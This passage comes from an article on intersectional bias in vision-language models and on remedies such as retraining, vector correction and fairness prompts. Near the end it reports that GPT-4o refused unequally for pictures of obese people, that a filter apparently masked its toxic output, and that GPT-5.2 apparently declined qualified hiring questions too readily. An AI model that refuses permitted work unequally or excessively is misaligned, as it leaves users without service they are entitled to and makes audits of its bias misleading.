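| Race and gender | 1.02 → 0.77 | 1.40 → 1.16 | 0.98 → 0.79 |
| Physical characteristics and gender | 0.87 → 0.71 | 1.28 → 1.02 | 0.92 → 0.81 |
| Physical characteristics and race | 1.19 → 0.87 | 1.55 → 1.13 | 1.12 → 0.97 |

MaxSkew is a logarithm, so a score of 1.02 means the most favoured subgroup typically got about 2.8 times its fair share of the retrieved pictures, and 0.77 means about 2.2 times. All nine scores fell, even though the retraining did not include the test occupations.

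Chance can also produce high scores, and filling the 12 places in the race and gender test at random would give an average score of about 1.02. The fall in CLIP's score still means that the retrained model filled the places more evenly.

Retraining helped less on real photographs. After CLIP was retrained on race and gender, its skew fell by 25% on the generated pictures, but by 19% on VisoGender (from 0.269 to 0.219) and 12% on PATA (from 0.323 to 0.283), which are both collections of real photographs. The researchers could test only one attribute at a time on these collections, so the evidence that retraining reduces skew for combinations of attributes comes entirely from generated pictures.

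Retraining also made CLIP worse at recognising objects. Its accuracy fell from 59.25% to 55.38% on ImageNet, a standard test, and from 83.43% to 79.72% on Caltech256. The drop on Caltech256 means 22% more mistakes, though Howard and colleagues call the loss minimal. They had not tuned the training to protect accuracy, and they suggest mixing in real photographs might give a better balance.

### Correcting the vectors

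A cheaper approach leaves the model alone and edits its vectors. Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, start with a phrase such as "a photo of a doctor" and have a language model rewrite it for each subgroup, for example as "a photo of an old female doctor". The differences between the rewritten phrases' vectors give the directions for gender and age. Removing the part of a vector that lies along those directions makes it equally similar to every subgroup, but can also remove useful information. The researchers therefore remove only some of it:

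u = α × a + √(1 − α²) × c

Here a is the direction of the vector's gender and age part, c is the direction of everything else, and α sets how much of the first part remains. Suppose the original vector is (0.6, 0.8), where the first number holds the gender and age information. Removing that part completely gives (0, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.80 to the original. The method instead sets α to about 0.24, which gives (0.24, 0.97) and a similarity of 0.92. This keeps about 40% of the gender and age part and causes about 40% of the distortion of complete removal.

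Lian and colleagues had CLIP judge whether celebrities were blond, and compared its accuracy across four subgroups: young women, old women, young men and old men. The correction reduced the gap only slightly, from 45.0 to 40.1 points on one measure and from 25.1 to 23.6 on another. An overall accuracy score also rose slightly, from 54.0 to 56.5.

They also tested two older methods that correct only the text vectors. On one photo collection, these reduced the skew between women and men from 0.203 to about 0.14. On another, where the subgroups combined gender with skin tone, they did not reduce the skew, which went from 0.134 to 0.136 and 0.138. The new method, which corrects both pictures and text, reduced it to 0.101. The two tests used different photographs, but the results suggest that someone who checked only gender could wrongly conclude that the older methods had solved the problem.

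*Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) describes a way to reduce bias in chatbots by finding and adjusting the internal units that encode social attributes. After the adjustment, the chatbot InternVL2 showed no statistically significant gender difference in its "yes" answers for most occupations tested. The paper also reports less skew for combinations of attributes.

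### Asking the model to be fair

Users who cannot alter a model can still change the prompt. In their study of written descriptions, Howard and colleagues added five different instructions to a request for five keywords about a person's characteristics. The pictures varied in gender and physical characteristics. The next table shows the toxicity gap within sets of matched pictures, at the 90th percentile. The last three columns are derived from the published changes.

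| Model | No instruction | General principle | Direct order | Polite reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| LLaVA-13b | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| LLaVA-7b | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| LLaVA-Gemma | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

The principle, placed before the request, stated that people should not be judged on race, gender, age, body type or other physical characteristics. The order and the reminder came after the request and made nearly the same point. Yet with InstructBLIP, the order halved the gap, while the reminder slightly widened it. All five instructions widened the gap in LLaVA-Gemma, the smallest model, which may be less able to follow several instructions at once. Newer models probably follow instructions more reliably, but developers would still have to test the exact wording on the model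 they use.

A smaller toxicity gap also doesn't show that the model treats everyone alike. An instruction to ignore body type may only stop it from writing "fat", and the model could still give obese people lower job ratings. The researchers did not test whether the instructions changed those ratings.

Some of the bias may come from the language model inside the chatbot. Howard and colleagues gave language models a written description of each person instead of a picture, and found that the models' toxicity gaps correlated with those of the chatbots built on them, at between 0.50 and 0.77. They suggest correcting the language model before adding vision. However, most of the chatbots had larger gaps than their language models, so this would probably not be enough.

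### Training for several attributes at once

Developers can also build fairness into training by having the model minimise

prediction error + λ × unfairness

where a larger λ gives fairness more weight. The result depends on how they define unfairness. In the first invented table, where the subgroups' differences cancelled out, a penalty on the gender gap and a penalty on the race gap would both be zero. Training would have nothing to correct. A penalty on differences between the four subgroups would detect the problem. Where the right answers are known, multicalibration, described earlier, can also correct errors in subgroups.

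Even when each penalty targets a single attribute, adding more penalties does not always help. *FairEnc* (2026) tested this on a vision-language model that detects glaucoma, an eye disease. Correcting for gender and ethnicity together worked better than correcting for either alone. Correcting for race and language together worked worse than correcting for each separately, and gave the lowest accuracy of any combination tested. Race and language were both unevenly related to glaucoma in the data, and the paper suggests that this made the two corrections interfere with each other. Adding gender or ethnicity as a third attribute reduced the damage.

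### Can fixing one bias worsen another?

Closing a gender gap can widen a racial gap, as the second invented table shows. That model gave adverse answers to 5.5% of men and 9% of women, including 7% of the 400 white women and 25% of the 50 Black women. Suppose a developer closes the gender gap by reversing 16 adverse answers about women, starting with the most borderline cases, and all 16 happen to concern white women. Women's overall rate falls to about 5.4%, so a gender audit would show almost no gap. But white women's rate falls to 3% while Black women's stays at 25%, and the gap between Black and white people grows from 5.5 to 7.5 points.

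Sampath, Mohammad and Ramachandranpillai (2024), in *Fairness at Every Intersection*, report a similar effect in a model that uses hospital records to predict which emergency patients will be admitted. They applied reject option classification, a common method that changes a model's least certain decisions to make outcomes more equal across groups. They then divided the lowest group's rate of predicted admission by the highest group's, so 1 means equal rates.

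| Groups compared | Before | After the common method | After their own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.991 |
| Race | 0.812 | 0.752 | 0.856 |
| Race and gender | 0.709 | 0.675 | 0.711 |

The common method lowered the model's predicted admission rate for Asian women from 51.1% to 42.6%. Sampath and colleagues got identical results whether they corrected for gender, race or both. They conclude that correcting for gender created additional bias by race, but correcting for race also made racial equality worse. The results therefore suggest that the method suited these data badly, and they are only weak evidence of a trade-off between gender and race.

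Their own method trains a separate model on each pair of subgroups and combines the models' votes. It helped with race but barely changed the ratio for the combined subgroups. It did better on a second dataset, which they had sampled to contain more bias, raising the combined ratio from 0.809 to 0.880.

Broader evidence comes from image generators. Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigate One, Skew Another?*, corrected eight kinds of bias, one at a time, in Stable Diffusion's pictures of 26 occupations. Other biases got worse in over 29% of cases. In a separate test, making pictures of athletes more ethnically diverse made them less diverse by gender, because the generator drew South Asian athletes mostly as men. Some of the 29% could be sampling variation, but the athlete result has an obvious mechanism, and the researchers' advance estimates of such side effects correlated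 at 0.65 with what happened after correction.

Shukla and colleagues used these estimates to choose which bias to correct next. Their method took fewer steps than a standard one and left less bias (a score of 0.33 compared with 0.52). By default, it aims for equal numbers of each group, but a user can set another target.

*Men Also Do Laundry* found that correcting bias for single attributes can increase bias for combinations of attributes. The attributes it studied are mostly things in a picture, such as a computer and a keyboard, so it supports the general point but doesn't show a trade-off between gender and race. None of these studies tested judgments of faces, where trade-offs are plausible but still need to be measured.

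### Questions a face cannot answer

All these remedies are meant to make a model's answers more equal, but Khazaie and colleagues argue in *FairLens* that models should often give no answer. They showed eight models 1,505 real faces of adults aged 25 to 65 and asked 69 questions about hiring, law and health. Some of the 38 multiple-choice questions gave the evidence needed to answer, for example by stating that an applicant was qualified. Others asked for something the researchers thought a face could not reveal, such as whether the person was a police officer or a suspect, and the correct choice was "Cannot tell". An answer counted as sound if it followed the evidence, or if the model declined to answer when there was none.

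The table gives results for five of the models. Its second column covers 14 questions about a person's role or condition, and each gap is the difference between the highest and lowest groups.

| Model | Sound answers | Answered when it should have declined | Gap in answering (points) | Gap in adverse answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5 | 93.8% | 5.4% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| InternVL3 | 88.1% | 7.8% | 2.8 | 0.3 |
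| GPT-5.2 | 77.1% | 6.9% | 4.4 | 0.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 35.0% | 82.2% | 9.3 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 21.9% | 99.0% | 0.7 | 6.2 |

Llama-3.2-Vision almost never declined to guess a person's job, health or criminality, whoever was in the picture. An audit that compared only how often it answered for each group would therefore rate it the fairest of the eight models. But a model that answers 99% of the time has little room to differ between groups on that measure, and its answers can still be biased. A model that called every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would have no gap in how often it answered. Llama-3.2-Vision had the largest gap in adverse answers, and on health questions it gave them for 58.0% of men and 46.2% of women.

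On the same health questions, 0.9% of InternVL3's answers about Black people were adverse, compared with 0.1% of its answers about Asian people, a gap of only 0.8 points but a ninefold ratio. The ratio is fragile because there were only 1,026 answers about Asian people (six questions about each of 171 people), so 0.1% is about one answer. A second adverse answer would have roughly halved the ratio. Khazaie and colleagues report no confidence intervals and did not compare subgroups such as older Black women.

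The argument that equal treatment is the wrong target is convincing for questions about criminality or profession. A model that labels everyone a suspect treats groups equally without protecting anyone. The argument is less convincing for some health questions. A grimace is some evidence that a patient appears to be in pain, yet the benchmark marks "yes" as wrong for every picture. A few of the answers that lower a model's health score may therefore be reasonable.

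The results also help assess the objection, raised at the start, that forced choices exaggerate how often models judge people. Given the option to decline, Ovis2.5 took it about 95% of the time on the 14 questions. But declining in a multiple-choice test does not guarantee caution elsewhere. When the researchers asked for free text, another model, acting as judge, flagged 10.0% of InternVL3's responses as biased, despite InternVL3's high score for sound answers. The judge flagged responses about people aged 60 and over more often than those about people under 30 (21.5% compared with 15.8% in hiring). Some questions asked InternVL3 to list mistaken impressions that others might form, so the judge may have flagged descriptions of other people's prejudice as well as biased responses.

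### Refusals can be unequal too

A model can treat people unequally by declining to answer. When Howard and colleagues asked GPT-4o for five keywords about a person's characteristics, it refused for 4.0% of pictures of obese men and 5.9% of pictures of obese women. For people who were skinny, young, old or tattooed, the rate was between 0.6% and 1.5%. The pictures were generated and otherwise closely matched, so body shape probably caused most of the difference.

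Whether gender and body shape interact in GPT-4o's refusals depends on whether the gender gap is measured as a difference or a ratio. GPT-4o refused more often for women than for men, by 1.9 percentage points among obese people and 0.7 points among skinny people. But the ratio of women's refusal rate to men's was higher among skinny people (1.9) than among obese people (1.5).

The researchers suspect that a filter blocked offensive text about obese people after the model had produced it, but they could not check this in a commercial product. If they are right, the refusals prevented some insults but made GPT-4o look less biased, because blocked text is not scored for toxicity. An obese person who wants a photograph described still gets worse service. Auditors should therefore count refusals as an outcome and compare them across subgroups.

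A safer design would have the model decide whether to decline based on the question, before considering the face. It would refuse to judge anyone's honesty or criminality, but would still describe a smile or a headscarf. Even then, a model can decline too readily. GPT-5.2 gave sound answers to only 67.4% of the hiring questions, most of which stated the applicant's qualifications. Many of the questions offered only "yes" or "no", and the scoring counted any other reply as wrong, so refusals may explain part of its low score.

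Developers can also rely on customers to show restraint, as Amazon does with its warning about gender labels, but such a warning works only if customers follow it.

When a question has a right answer, such as a person's age, a system can answer the clear cases and decline the uncertain ones, as under Challenge 25. This can also affect groups unequally, because some may have to prove their age by other means more often than others. Suppose an estimator is right on average for two groups of 30-year-olds, but its errors have a standard deviation of 3 years in one group and 5 in the other. It would judge about 5% of the first group and 16% of the second to be under 25, and send them for a document check.
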